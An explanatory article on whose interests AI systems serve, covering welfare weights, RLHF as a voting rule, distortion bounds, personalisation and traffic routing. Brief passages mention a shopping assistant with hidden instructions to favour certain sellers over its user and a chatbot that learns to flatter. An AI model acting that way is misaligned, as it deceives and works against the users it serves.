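# Individual and aggregate objectives in AI systems: whose interests are served, and how users can tell

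## What it means to optimise for one user or for many

Individual and aggregate objectives differ in whose outcomes an artificial intelligence (AI) system should improve. Developers build most AI systems to maximise a measured quantity, such as correct diagnoses, minutes saved on a journey, clicks on a feed or the marks people give to a chatbot's answers. An individual objective counts only the outcome for the person using the system at that moment, while an aggregate objective adds up or averages the outcomes of everyone who uses the system, or of everyone it affects. Both objectives often lead to the same output. When they don't, some user gets a worse result than the system could have given, and may never find out.

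Doctors with many patients and judges with many offenders also have to decide whether to do what is best in each case or what is best overall. Economists studied this problem long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from welfare economics, the study of how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

### Objective function, policy and utility

The objective function is the quantity that a developer builds or trains a system to maximise. The policy is the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) uses a bank's lending system as one example. Let X be what the bank knows about an applicant, and let the policy h(X) equal 1 when the system approves the loan and 0 when it refuses. If Y measures repayment and c is the threshold above which lending is profitable for the bank, the objective is the average of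 h(X) · (Y − c) over all applicants. The best policy approves everyone whose predicted Y is at least c and refuses everyone else, regardless of how badly they need the money.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists infer it from choices. For example, someone who is indifferent between two apples and three euros values the apples at three euros. Kasy points out that such choices show how one person ranks outcomes but do not allow comparisons between people. Whoever writes a formula that adds up utilities must therefore judge how to put different people on one scale.

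### The two formulas

Write uᵢ for the utility of user i. The individual objective counts that user and nobody else:

maximise uᵢ

The aggregate objective counts everyone, each with a weight wᵢ:

maximise W = Σ wᵢuᵢ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

W is a total when every weight is 1 and an average when every weight is 1/n. For a fixed population, the total and the average favour the same outputs. Giving one user a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 turns the aggregate formula into the individual one, so the two formulas differ only in their weights.

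The weights determine how much loss to one user the system will accept for a gain to another. If w₁ is twice w₂, the system will accept a loss of almost two units for user 2 to gain one unit for user 1. Equal weights are also a choice. Kasy gives the example of simply summing money across people, as some work in law and economics does, which counts an extra euro for a billionaire as much as an extra euro for someone who is starving.

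The provider, meaning the company or body that runs the system and sets its objective, also sets the weights, though it may never write them down. The weights are explicit in federated learning, where several data holders, such as hospitals, jointly train one model without handing over their raw records, and a central server combines their contributions. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, write the shared objective as a weighted sum of the participants' own objectives, which is the same as the aggregate formula. According to *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), each participant's weight is normally its share of the data. If one hospital has 9,000 records and another has 1,000, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Each record then counts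 equally, so the larger hospital counts nine times as much as the smaller one, though the engineer who chose to weight by records may have seen this as a routine technical detail.

In most commercial systems, the weights are harder to see. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) observe in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that current training methods often compress many aims into a single reward, a preference score or an averaged human judgement. They argue that keeping separate scores for aims such as helpfulness and privacy would not be enough either, because a list of scores does not settle whose interests count. Kasy suggests working backwards from the decisions a society makes to the weights that would justify them, and reading those weights as a measure of who has power. The same method could in principle work on a single AI system, given enough knowledge of its outputs and what they were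 worth to people.

### A worked example

Suppose a system serves two users, A and B, and can produce three outputs.

| Output | Utility for A | Utility for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the system must give both users the same output, Z gives the highest total. But A would prefer X and B would prefer Y, so each could fairly complain that the system had a better output for them.

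If the provider can personalise the output for each user, A gets X, B gets Y, and the total rises from 12 to 19. The provider is still maximising the total, but doing so now gives each user exactly what that user would have picked. The conflict arose because both users had to receive the same output, not because the provider added up their utilities.

With a shared output, the result depends on the weights given to A and B. A's weight is between 0 and 1, and B's is the remainder. The system produces Z for everybody when A's weight is between one third and 0.6, X when it is above 0.6, and Y when it is below one third. With personalisation, the system produces X for A and Y for B under any positive weights.

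A higher total can also leave someone worse off. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of expected utilities weighted by how common each type of user is, from uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the system than alone. Suppose A could reach 7 without help and B could reach 3. Output Z then raises the total from 10 to 12 but leaves A one point worse off than without the system. Z therefore increases welfare without providing uplift, whereas personalisation achieves both.

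A participant in A's position might leave. Yashwanth and colleagues design their method around this possibility. They assume that a hospital or company keeps contributing only while the shared model beats its own model on data it has held back for testing. This protection depends on having a baseline, such as the hospital's own model, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a lease usually does not have one.

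### The loop between a user's data and a user's results

Personalisation needs information, because a system that cannot tell A from B has to treat them alike or hand out X and Y at random. Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, measures the value of being able to tell people apart as the best average welfare when the planner can see people's traits minus the best average when it cannot. In the example, that is 9.5 minus 6, or 3.5 per person. The value is never negative, and it is zero when one output is best for everybody.

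Users supply much of that information in a loop. When a user types, clicks or drives, the provider records it and uses the record, along with everyone else's, to train or adjust the system towards its objective. The same user then receives the system's outputs, and the provider records their reaction.

*TransAct* (2023) describes a recommendation model at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that reads users' most recent actions. The model performed better when it ran for all traffic than it had in the online experiment. The paper's explanation is that a more responsive feed drew more clicks and saves, and retraining on this new behaviour strengthened the effect. The reported improvement is in engagement, which can rise without increasing anybody's utility.

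Chatbots have a slower version of the loop. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Most left it to users to opt out, and some offered no way to do so. Privacy policies are weak evidence of what a company does with any particular conversation, and King and colleagues found that the policies often lacked essential information. They do show that the people who receive a chatbot's answers are commonly also a source of its training data.

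Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes that users have no access to the developer's training data, evaluation procedures or monitoring, and cannot verify that a system is working in their interests. They also do not see what other users receive. In the example, B gets Z, a decent 6, without learning that Y existed. When A gets X, A cannot tell whether the system personalises or gives everybody X because it puts more weight on A's interests.

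### When the two objectives coincide

If a personalised system can choose each user's output freely, and each user's utility uᵢ depends only on their own output, then it can maximise each term of the weighted sum W without affecting the others. Maximising W is then the same as maximising every uᵢ, for any positive weights.

Manski states the assumptions for a planner choosing treatments. The planner must be utilitarian, so that welfare is a plain sum or average. No shared limit, such as a fixed budget, may make one person's treatment depend on another's. One person's outcome must not depend on the treatments others receive. The planner must also already know how people respond to treatment, because otherwise there is a reason to try different treatments on different people and learn from the results.

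The best choice for each person can differ from the best policy for the group when the group's objective is not a plain sum of individual outcomes. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, Manski (2005) imagines a new disease with two treatments, a and b. One saves everyone who takes it and the other saves no one, and the probability that b is the one that works is 0.7. Each person choosing alone takes b, and a planner who maximises the expected number of survivors gives b to everyone. A planner who values the logarithm of the survival rate cannot accept any chance of losing everybody, and so gives b to 70% of people and a to the other 30%.

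In practice the two objectives come apart in five main ways:

- One model serves many users, as when a developer trains a chatbot on many people's comparisons of its answers, and its behaviour settles on a compromise like Z.
- Users share a limited resource, so that the quickest road for one driver slows down the others.
- The system has something to learn, and gives one user an option that looks worse today because the result will help later users.
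- A risk that pays off on average over thousands of users may be a bad one for a person who takes it once.
- The provider puts a company metric, such as clicks or revenue, where the users' utilities would stand.

### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, includes a similar distinction. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define direct alignment as a system pursuing goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others. Social alignment means pursuing goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

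In one example, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. The two concepts differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on other people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. Social alignment requires the operator to give externalities the weight society would give them, but not to remove them all.

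Korinek and Balwit use a social welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome for society as a whole, as their benchmark. The equal-weight sum is one such formula. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome only by how well off the worst-off person is; with a shared output, it would also rank Z highest. Korinek and Balwit concede that the benchmark is unattainable in practice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can turn many people's rankings into one coherent social ranking unless a single person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a socially aligned system respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees, since beyond these there may be no social preference for it to follow.

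The user's place in this scheme depends on who operates the system. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean the entity that creates, runs and controls the system, and they acknowledge that different parties may do each of these things. Someone who builds a program and runs it at home is both operator and user, so direct alignment means serving that person. When a provider operates the system, direct alignment means serving the provider. The user is then one of the many people whose welfare social alignment takes into account, and neither concept singles them out. A system that always produces Z could be aligned with both a provider that wants the largest total and a society that weights A and B equally, even though A would get 6 instead of 10.

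Other accounts treat the user as a separate party. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party over another among the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The cases it lists include the developer gaining at the user's expense, the user at society's, and society at the user's. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three "principals" whom the model should help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. ("Operator" here means a business customer, a narrower sense than Korinek and Balwit's.) LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another, so calling a system "aligned"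 is incomplete without saying for whom. He groups end users with companies, as people directly involved in the system, and contrasts both with the wider public. For a consumer product, this grouping hides the most awkward division, between the company and its customers.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant that a platform offers to its users and that has hidden instructions to favour certain sellers, even when a lower price is available elsewhere. Such an assistant works at least partly for the platform.

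### A total of welfare and a total of revenue

The platform's objective in that case may well be an aggregate, namely its total revenue from all users. Suppose that in the example the provider earns 1 for delivering X, 5 for Y and 2 for Z. Serving each user's first choice brings in 6 and gives the users a combined utility of 19. Serving Y to both brings in 10, but the users' combined utility falls to 9, because B gets the ideal output and A gets nothing of value. A provider maximising revenue would therefore serve Y to both, even though it could personalise the output.

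"The system optimises for its users as a whole" can describe two different sums. They move together when users pay for what helps them and leave when it stops helping, but diverge when users cannot judge the output, cannot easily leave, or are not the ones paying. Kasy argues that if companies primarily maximise profit, ethical considerations inside them are either cosmetic or serve profit, and that bringing the two sums closer together requires outside pressure from regulators, unions, journalists and courts.

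OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) refers to a commitment headed "No other objectives", under which the company intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue. The commitment identifies user benefit as the quantity to add up, but leaves open what the company should do when benefiting one user leaves another worse off.

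## Training one model on many people's preferences

Millions of people with different tastes use the same chatbot, and its developer shapes the answers with judgements pooled from many people. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on people's comparisons of its answers. RLHF often comes close to maximising users' average utility, but it maximises a different quantity, and the two are sometimes highest for different answers.

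### From comparisons to a policy

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of RLHF in detail. In the first stage, the developer collects comparisons from annotators, who each see a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the better one. The developer then pools these judgments, usually without passing on the annotators' identities to the next stage.

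The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score r, to all the comparisons at once. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The developer picks the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

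In the last stage the developer tunes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the chatbot could adopt any behaviour at all, the result would be

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(t·r(y))

where t is the strength of the tuning. A small t keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and a very large t puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong tuning also magnifies mistakes, since a tiny gap in scores can then move a lot of probability.

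### The mythical user

Giving each answer a single score is reasonable if annotators mostly agree and differ only through lapses of attention. If their preferences differ, the fitted reward describes what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical" user. This user's preferences best explain all the annotators' choices taken together, but may not resemble those of any real person.

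Suppose 60% of users rate answer x at 0.6 and answer y at 0.4, while the other 40% rate x at 0 and y at 1. Each user's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utility gap multiplied by β, a number for how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. At β = 10, someone in the majority has a gap of 0.2 and picks x with probability σ(2), or 88%. Someone in the minority has a gap of 1 and picks x about once in 22,000 comparisons. Over the whole population, x wins

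0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.528

or about 52.8% of the time. To match that figure, the reward model scores x about 0.11 above y. The mythical user is therefore almost indifferent and leans very slightly towards x. Nobody in the population is like this: most people mildly prefer x, and the rest get nothing from it.

If the starting model gives x and y equally often, tuning raises the share of x to 53% at strength t = 1, 76% at t = 10, and 99.7% at t = 50. Without the closeness penalty, the chatbot always produces x. But the average utility of x is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, while that of y is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. RLHF therefore misses the individual objective for the 40% of users who prefer y, and it also misses the aggregate objective.

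Now let β be 5, with the same people and the same utilities. The majority picks x only 73% of the time, x wins about 44% of comparisons, and RLHF chooses y. It switches to x just above β = 8. Oddly, people who report their preferences more accurately get a worse result. This happens because people with mild preferences slip often and people with strong ones hardly ever do, so the slips show how much people care. As β rises, the slips disappear and every comparison becomes a plain vote, which the 60% majority wins.

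A better analysis of the same data would not help, because a population with different preferences could produce the same data. If everyone rated x at 0.6 and y at about 0.589, x would again win 52.8% of comparisons at β = 10, but this time x would be the better choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They define "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. With hidden context, no procedure can always rank answers by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. They also show that RLHF ranks answers correctly if, roughly, people's utilities scatter around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next.

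Training one model on many people's preferences can harm a minority of users, as in the hypothetical case of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college.

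### RLHF as a voting rule

With two answers and no closeness penalty, RLHF picks whichever wins more comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that with more than two, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the pool of answers, so tuning without a penalty picks the answer with the highest score.

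The proof is short. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, no small change to r(y) can improve the fit. Working this out gives, for every answer y,

Borda score of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents z

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. The argument assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to score every answer separately. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues later worked out what it means for RLHF.

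They also showed that the rule replaces each person's utilities with percentiles, so an answer's Borda score is its average position in people's own rankings. In the earlier example, users A and B both rank output Z second, while X and Y are each ranked first by one user and last by the other. If A and B always choose the output they prefer, all three outputs have the same Borda score, although Z has the highest total utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring strength of feeling has one advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

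The Borda rule favours answers that compare reasonably well with many alternatives over answers that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

They also discuss a technical weakness, which is that near-duplicate answers can change the winner. Suppose x beats y in 53% of comparisons and beats a third answer z in 70%, while y beats z in 75%. Adding up win rates gives x 1.23 and y 1.22, so x comes first. Adding a paraphrase of z to the pool changes the sums to 1.93 for x and 1.97 for y, so y comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This matters more for chatbots than for elections because a language model asked for candidate answers will readily produce many paraphrases of the same one.

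### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with distortion. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method delivers, and distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. For the single population in the β = 10 example, the ratio is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8.

Their theorems all assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit, so none of the losses come from small samples. The other assumptions vary by result.

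| Method | Must stay close to the starting model? | Further assumptions | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | No | One comparison per user, many possible answers | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | Either | None on the population, the sampling of pairs or the starting model | At most about β/2 |
| RLHF | No | Developer draws the two answers in a pair independently | Between about β and the order of β² |
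| RLHF | Yes | Same, but compared answers differ greatly from the starting model's | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF | Yes | Developer draws the two answers in a linked way | No upper limit |

The lower bound in the top row comes from a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. At β = 10, one such population has about 9% of users who value one answer, a, at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 91% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. The minority's strong preference for a exactly balances the majority's weak preference against it. Answer a has five times the average utility of any other, but no one could identify it from the comparison data.

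If each user supplies two or more comparisons, a method could in principle use patterns within one person's choices. The bound then applies only to methods that avoid favouring an answer that loses head-to-head to every other answer. Both RLHF and Nash learning are such methods.

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score per answer. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each produces an answer and the payoff is how often people prefer one to the other. The developer looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Such a policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the unknown policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by trapping the curve σ between two straight lines. Writing U for average utility, they get

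(win rate of π against π′) − ½ ≤ β · (¼·U(π) − ℓ·U(π′)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

If π is the Nash policy and π′ the best one, the left-hand side cannot be negative, so U(π′)/U(π) is at most ¼ divided by ℓ. This upper bound is about β/2 for large β and matches the lower bound exactly. To estimate a realistic β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 about 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the upper bound about 2.34.

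Nash learning would still choose x in the example with β = 10, because x wins most comparisons. Its advantage is that the loss has an upper limit, and on this point it differs greatly from RLHF once the closeness requirement is added.

Consider three answers at β = 10. Almost everyone rates c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but 3 users in 10,000 rate b at 1 and the others at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the minority gives b slightly more wins against c than a gets. If c appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine the scores, and b ends up above a. This does harm only if the chatbot can't produce c. Suppose the starting model almost never produces c, and the closeness requirement stops it from learning to. Training then favors b over a, although a's average utility is more than 300 times as high.

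The problem also affects model rankings. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, ranks the models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top model may therefore be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one. They are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which links the choice of the two models in each pair.

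### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model's own distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studied that case and found a much more favorable result for RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the tuning stage. In a representative setting, this method's distortion grows like β·B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. When these frequencies match, distortion is of the order of β, the same order as for Nash learning.

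In the three-answer example, the loss is enormous because the mismatch over c is enormous. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This rules out the most alarming reading of the 2025 theorems. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are about to tune, and to be wary of data gathered on a different one. RLHF still does not reliably maximise average utility, since a distortion of order β allows a several-fold loss.

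In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) found that, under a technical assumption about the data, RLHF fits a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is that user's chance of picking a given answer. The weight is largest for users who are about equally likely to pick either answer and falls towards zero as users become more certain. In the β = 10 example, p(1 − p) is about 0.1 for the majority and 0.00005 for the minority. RLHF therefore weights users, as the aggregate formula does, but no one chose the weights, and they are smallest for the users who care most.

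Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, changes one line of the training procedure. It trains the reward model to predict only which of two answers more people prefer, not how large the majority is. This recovers the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The utilities in the example with x and y aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator would also choose x there at β = 10. In a test on simulated people calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry, the trained reward disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, down from 12% under standard RLHF.

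Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat training on many people's preferences as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine such preferences into one decision. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of an answer, that the choices the system faces in use resemble those in training, and that there is no extra tuning strength. Under these conditions, RLHF has the same average effect on everyone as picking a random annotator for each question and doing what that person would choose. In the example, users get x 52.8% of the time and y otherwise, for an average utility of 0.49, which is below the 0.64 from always giving y but above the 0.36 from strong tuning.

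On this view, a person's influence depends on how many of the comparisons come from them. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose that developers choose the weights openly and add floors, so that nobody's expected utility falls below a set level. Mathematically, a floor works like extra weight. The planner maximises the weighted sum from the aggregate formula, but raises wᵢ for anyone whose expected utility would otherwise fall below the floor.

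One test used comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 annotators. Both RLHF and plain maximisation of the total left some people worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevented this but lowered the average somewhat, and most of the drop came from a small number of people whose tastes clashed with everyone else's. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in which outcome they wanted, and their preferences conflicted less.

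Whether annotators have reason to answer honestly also depends on how their answers are combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count rewards tactical voting, because annotators can help their favourite by ranking a close rival last. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that annotators do best by answering honestly when they make no mistakes and the system uses the random-annotator lottery to choose between each pair of answers.

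### What personalisation repairs

All of these methods optimise a single policy for all users. Personalisation removes the conflict here, as it did for users A and B. Giving x to the majority and y to the minority raises average utility to 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the best single answer. Providers increasingly have the information to personalise answers, from saved settings, custom instructions and chatbots' memory of earlier conversations.

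Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a training method in which the developer names groups of users in advance. The groups may overlap, as with people over 60 and people who work from home. The method keeps a separate policy for each group and blends the policies for all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it shifts weight towards the policies that would have done better. It guarantees that average utility in every named group at once is within a factor of about β/2 of the best that any one fixed policy could give that group.

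The factor is the same as before, and it cannot improve when group membership gives no information about people's tastes. A group's distortion approaches 1 when almost all its members share a favourite answer and the closeness requirement allows the system to give it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the ratings to measure utility. Average distortion for each method's worst-served group was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 with a coffee served at random. Training on everybody's pooled preferences raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. The study was exploratory, and the researchers picked the groups partly after looking at some of the data, so the figures illustrate the effect but don't measure its usual size.

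### What personalisation leaves

Tailoring answers to groups or individuals requires data on each of them. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, the main error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. Matching the full population's precision for a group that makes up 1% of users therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons overall, and halving the group's error takes four times as many as that. A single user who has rated only a few answers has provided very little of the data needed.

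Some methods use data from other people to help learn each user's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one that places users on a shared map of tastes, much as political scientists place voters on a left–right scale, and learns rewards tailored to each position. But the survey also notes that even finding the best single policy may require knowing which annotator made each comparison, or at least what type of person they were, and often nobody kept that record.

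More data would not settle cases where the output for one person affects someone else. If two patients want the same kidney, the system cannot personalise the allocation for each of them. It has to weigh them against each other, and tailoring its explanation to each patient does not change who gets the kidney.

Personalisation is also unsuitable for rules meant to apply to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. Training only on harmlessness cut this to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at identifying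 helpful answers to ordinary questions. A model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A chatbot tuned only to its own user's approval would resemble the helpfulness-only model, and it might also learn to flatter, which is also a problem with engagement metrics.

Distributional preference learning captures disagreement among annotators. The reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that the annotators applied different standards. Judging answers by the bottom of the range lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best version, with little loss of helpfulness. The developer still has to decide where to use this cautious score, which determines whose objection is enough to block an answer.

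### Uncommon tastes and average output

The way developers choose between finished models can also favour the majority's preferences. *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023) gives the example of a question with two possible answers, one preferred by two thirds of people and the other by one third. One model gives the answers in those proportions, and a rival always gives the more popular one. In head-to-head tests with random annotators, the rival wins about 56% of the time, so a developer who selects by win rate will pick it. But someone in the minority could have asked the first model several times and kept the answer they liked, which the rival would never give. The paper suggests scoring models by how much probability they gave to the answer people chose, which favours models whose answers reflect the spread of preferences in the population.

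Users can explain what they want, but that takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) mathematically models the trade-off between this effort and how well the output matches a user's preferences. A user can accept the AI's default output, which suits the average taste, spend time describing their preferences to get something closer, or do the task alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort. Each user picks the option with the smallest total of effort and remaining mismatch.

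Suppose writing a speech without AI takes an hour. For a user with ordinary tastes, the AI's default speech is slightly off, but this bothers them only as much as 5 minutes of extra work would, so they accept it. A second user minds the default as much as 50 minutes of work, but 30 minutes of instructions would reduce the mismatch to 10, so they give instructions. A third user's tastes are so unusual that getting even a passable draft would take 80 minutes of explaining, so they write the speech themselves. The second user's finished speech is the furthest from what they wanted, with a mismatch of 10 compared with 5 for the first user and 0 for the third. Castro and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model, where the people who lose the most of their own voice are those with tastes between the most typical and the most unusual.

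When everyone uses the AI, finished work should therefore vary less than people's tastes do, even though each person has made a sensible choice. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that fits this prediction. In it, AI help made short stories more creative but also more alike.

The effect can compound when developers train the next model on what people produced with the last one. The new default reflects a narrower range of tastes, unusual requests become harder to explain to the model, and more people settle for something near the middle. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". In their model, outputs can eventually become identical if everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's tastes can be.

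Filtering rare views out of the training data makes outputs more uniform and barely helps the majority, who would have accepted the default anyway. Easier ways to express a preference, such as saved instructions, make outputs more varied, and so does training on work that reflects distinctive tastes. Users' ability to work without the AI also limits how uniform outputs can get. In the simulations, as the AI's output narrows, the most unusual users stop using it and work alone. Their work then enters the next round of training data and widens the range again, some of them return, and the narrowing starts over.

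## Route guidance on shared roads

A navigation app gives each driver a separate route, so it personalises its outputs more fully than most chatbots do. Individual and aggregate objectives still conflict on the road, because each extra car slows down the others. Personalisation removed the conflict between users A and B because each one's utility depended only on their own output. On a road, A's journey time also depends on where the app sends B, so the app cannot give both of them the use of an otherwise empty street.

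### User equilibrium and system optimum

A user equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing only their own route. All the routes in use between two places then take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. The traffic researcher John Wardrop set out both ideas in 1952, and textbooks such as *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) still treat user equilibrium as the key idea in predicting traffic.

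An app that gives every driver the quickest available route has an individual objective and pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium. An app that minimises the total travel time of all drivers has an aggregate objective and directs traffic towards the system optimum.

The two patterns differ because of a cost that drivers have no reason to consider. Let x be the share of drivers who use a road and t(x) the time it takes them. Their combined time is x·t(x), and an extra driver increases it by the marginal cost:

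marginal cost = t(x) + x·t′(x)

Here t(x) is the extra driver's own travel time, t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic, and x·t′(x) is the delay that driver causes everyone else on the road. The routes in use have equal travel times at the user equilibrium and equal marginal costs at the system optimum.

### Two small networks

The economist Arthur Pigou described an example of this kind in 1920. A wide road and a narrow road join a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow one takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road is never slower, everybody takes it at the user equilibrium and needs 60 minutes. Each additional driver on the narrow road adds 120x minutes to total travel time, 60x for their own trip and 60x in delays to others. A driver on the wide road adds 60 minutes. The two are equal at the system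 optimum, where x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45.

In a different town, the bypass always takes 50 minutes and the town road takes 10 + 30x minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it. Even with everyone on it, the town road takes only 40 minutes, so nobody chooses the bypass. But each extra driver on the town road adds 10 + 60x minutes to the total travel time of all drivers, which reaches 50 when x is two thirds. At the system optimum, therefore, a third of the drivers take the bypass.

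| | Pigou's network | Bypass network |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's time at user equilibrium | 60 min | 40 min |
| Quicker road at system optimum | 30 min, for half the drivers | 30 min, for two thirds |
| Slower road at system optimum | 60 min, for half the drivers | 50 min, for one third |
| Average at system optimum | 45 min | 36.7 min |
| Slower-road driver compared with equilibrium | No change | 10 min worse |
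| What that driver could save by disobeying | 30 min | 20 min |

A driver on the slower road can complain of being worse off than before, which compares the journey with the user equilibrium. The driver can also complain of doing worse than they could, which compares it with the best route open to them while everyone else stays put. In Pigou's network only the second complaint is true, because nobody's journey gets longer but half the drivers could each cut theirs from 60 minutes to 30 by ignoring the app. In the bypass network both complaints are true for a third of the drivers.

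Drivers who complain that they could have had a faster journey have a weaker case than it seems. The journey on Pigou's narrow road takes 30 minutes only because half the drivers stay off it, and it would take 60 minutes again if they all used it. This reasoning does not apply to drivers on the bypass who complain that they are worse off than before, because they all had a 40-minute journey until the app began to coordinate traffic.

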